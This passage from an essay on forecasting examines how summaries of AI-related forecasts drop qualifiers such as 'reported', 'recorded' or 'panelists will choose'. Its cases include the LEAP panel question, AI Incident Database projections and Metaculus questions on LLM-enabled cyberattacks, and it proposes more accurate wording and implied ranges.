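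Working backwards from the published figure gives an even bigger gap. If every expert answered by thinking about the panel this way, the 23% average would imply a chance of rapid progress of (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The answers may therefore mix expected shares with probabilities, and there is no way to separate them now. Murphy and colleagues excluded another question, about AI tutoring in schools, from their analysis "due to substantial misinterpretation".

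The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote produces a number that can be used for scoring. The institute also argued that one question had little effect on the report's main findings, which seems fair. But it could also have asked for each expert's own probability, as the critics suggested, and scored only the panel question.

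After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording in his blog summary of the survey that December, so summaries can keep the qualifier when the original includes it.

A similar shortcut appears in a heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which states that most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. AGI here means an AI system that can outperform 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The institute had asked for the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%.

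The 2050 date is also conditional on their agreeing before 2100. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.80 × 0.50). The text below the heading explains both conditions.

Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities, which avoided the confusion with shares. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. The paper describes the answers as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario, but participants had estimated how likely a panel of experts was to choose each scenario as the best match. These probabilities are close only if the panel is likely to judge correctly.

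### Recorded incidents and all incidents

*AI Incident Forecasting*, a hackathon team's forecast of the growth of the AI Incident Database, predicts that "AI-related incidents could increase by 6-11x within the next five years". The team used the word "recorded" in its list of limitations but not in its announcement.

The team had reason to keep the word because it expected the EU's AI Act to increase recorded incidents at first, through better detection and reporting, and to reduce severe failures later. The number of recorded incidents could therefore rise while AI became safer.

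The announcement presents the forecasts as evidence about which risks deserve policymakers' attention. Uneven reporting could change that ranking. For 2030, the team's median forecast was 691 records of malicious misuse and 206 of AI system failures. If the database recorded 20% of misuse cases but only 5% of system failures, those records would represent about 3,500 cases of misuse and 4,100 system failures. Recording rates could differ this much because a failure inside a company's own network may have no outside victim to report it.

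### A "No" that could still be wrong

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take the absence of a report as proof that nothing happened. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) was about whether a major attack using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would occur before 2025. The 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4%, and the question resolved No.

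Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a copy of the question, reproduces the criteria. A Yes required credible sources to report that an attack using LLMs had done at least one of the following:

- killed someone
- caused at least $10 million in damage
- stopped a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million from carrying out its basic functions.

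A No resolution required that none of these things "occur", so an unreported attack fits neither rule. In practice, the question would resolve as No after such an attack.

An LLM's role in an attack is easy to miss. A hospital knows when its computers stop working, but it usually can't tell whether the attacker wrote the malware with a chatbot. The evidence may exist only in the attacker's files or the AI company's logs. One trader on Manifold asked whether mass phishing emails written by an LLM would count, and the resolution criteria don't settle that.

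As with the market on stolen weights, how reassuring a No should be depends on d. Suppose someone initially gave a 20% chance to a qualifying attack, and only a 10% chance that it would become public in time if such an attack happened. After a No, they should still put the chance that one happened at 0.18/0.98, or about 18%.

Metaculus resolved the question on 31 December 2024, the day it closed, which left investigators no time to finish. A later disclosure could still show that "No" was wrong if it linked an LLM to an attack before 2025 that caused one of the listed harms, because the criteria set a deadline for the attack but not for the report. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came too late to affect the answer, but the trial of a hacker arrested for a 2024 attack might reveal relevant evidence.

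### How the wording changed

The summaries of all three published forecasts left out a qualifier ("reported to the FBI", "panelists will choose" or "recorded"). Without it, readers have to look up the criteria to find out what an aggregate forecast measures. The 23% figure, for example, was an average of expected shares, which few people would guess from "23% chance".

Readers can also easily mistake a median forecast for a measurement. The 52% rise in cybercrime losses is based on medians, and the experts were very uncertain about the underlying amounts. Even for reported losses under rapid progress, they saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031, well above the median of $70 billion.

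These examples were chosen because their summaries went wrong, so they don't show how often summaries do. They also don't show how many readers were misled. Nobody seems to have studied whether people mistake forecasts of disclosure for forecasts of incidents.

The closest evidence comes from elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, 2021) describes a survey experiment in which probability forecasts confused some potential voters. A Towards Data Science article about the research, also titled *Projecting Confidence*, reports that about one person in ten mistook a candidate's chance of winning for a share of the vote. That mistake is the reverse of the LEAP error. Researchers could run a similar test by showing some people a heading about "cybercrime losses" and others one about "reported cybercrime losses", then asking both groups what the experts expected to rise.

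More accurate summaries needn't be much longer:

| Short version | More accurate version |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses would be 52% higher with rapid AI progress. | Experts' median forecast for losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $70 billion with rapid AI progress and $46 billion with slow progress. |
| Experts see a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. | The average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. |
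| AI incidents could increase 6- to 11-fold in five years. | If past trends continue, the AI Incident Database could record about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents in 2030, compared with 215 in 2024. |
| No major cyberattack used LLMs before 2025. | By the end of 2024, Metaculus had not found a credible report of an attack that met its criteria. |

### Publishing an implied range

A publisher can help readers who still want to know about the incidents themselves by giving the disclosure forecast, an assumed range for d or r, and the implied range for the hidden quantity. The first column below gives an invented forecast, and all the assumptions are illustrative.

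| | AI break-in next year | Cybercrime in 2031, rapid AI progress | AI incidents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 20% chance of a public report | $70 billion reported to the FBI | 1,250 to 2,500 records |
| **Assumption** | d is 40% to 80%, with no false reports | Victims report 10% to 20% of losses | r is 5% to 20% |
| **Implied range** | 25% to 50% chance of a break-in | $350 billion to $700 billion in total losses | 6,250 to 50,000 incidents |

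The publisher should also explain where the assumption came from. For cybercrime, the FBI's estimate that 20% of the Hive gang's victims reported to law enforcement is a rough guide, although it is a share of victims, not of money. For AI incidents, nobody has measured r, so the publisher should label the range as a guess.

Such ranges may be too wide to use. The top of the range for AI incidents is eight times the bottom, and the growth rate is even less certain. If r could be anywhere from 5% to 20% in both 2024 and 2030, the number of incidents could rise anywhere from 1.5-fold to 47-fold. Readers may also pick their own number from a range, perhaps the middle or the most alarming end. *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) discusses showing readers only intervals, but suggests that this would not be enough to stop them from working out the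 chance of winning.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. A regulator who would inspect AI companies if the chance of a break-in were above 20% can act on a range of 25% to 50%. If the threshold were 40%, the regulator couldn't decide from the range alone, but would know that better evidence about disclosure was worth getting. The range of 1.5-fold to 47-fold is probably no use to anyone. In a case like that, the publisher should give only the forecast of records and say that it doesn't show how fast incidents will grow.

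When comparing two scenarios, it can be more useful to calculate how much reporting would have to change to explain the whole difference between them. If victims report 15% of cybercrime losses with slow AI progress, they would have to report about 23% with rapid progress for total losses to be equal. Readers can then judge whether a rise that large is plausible.
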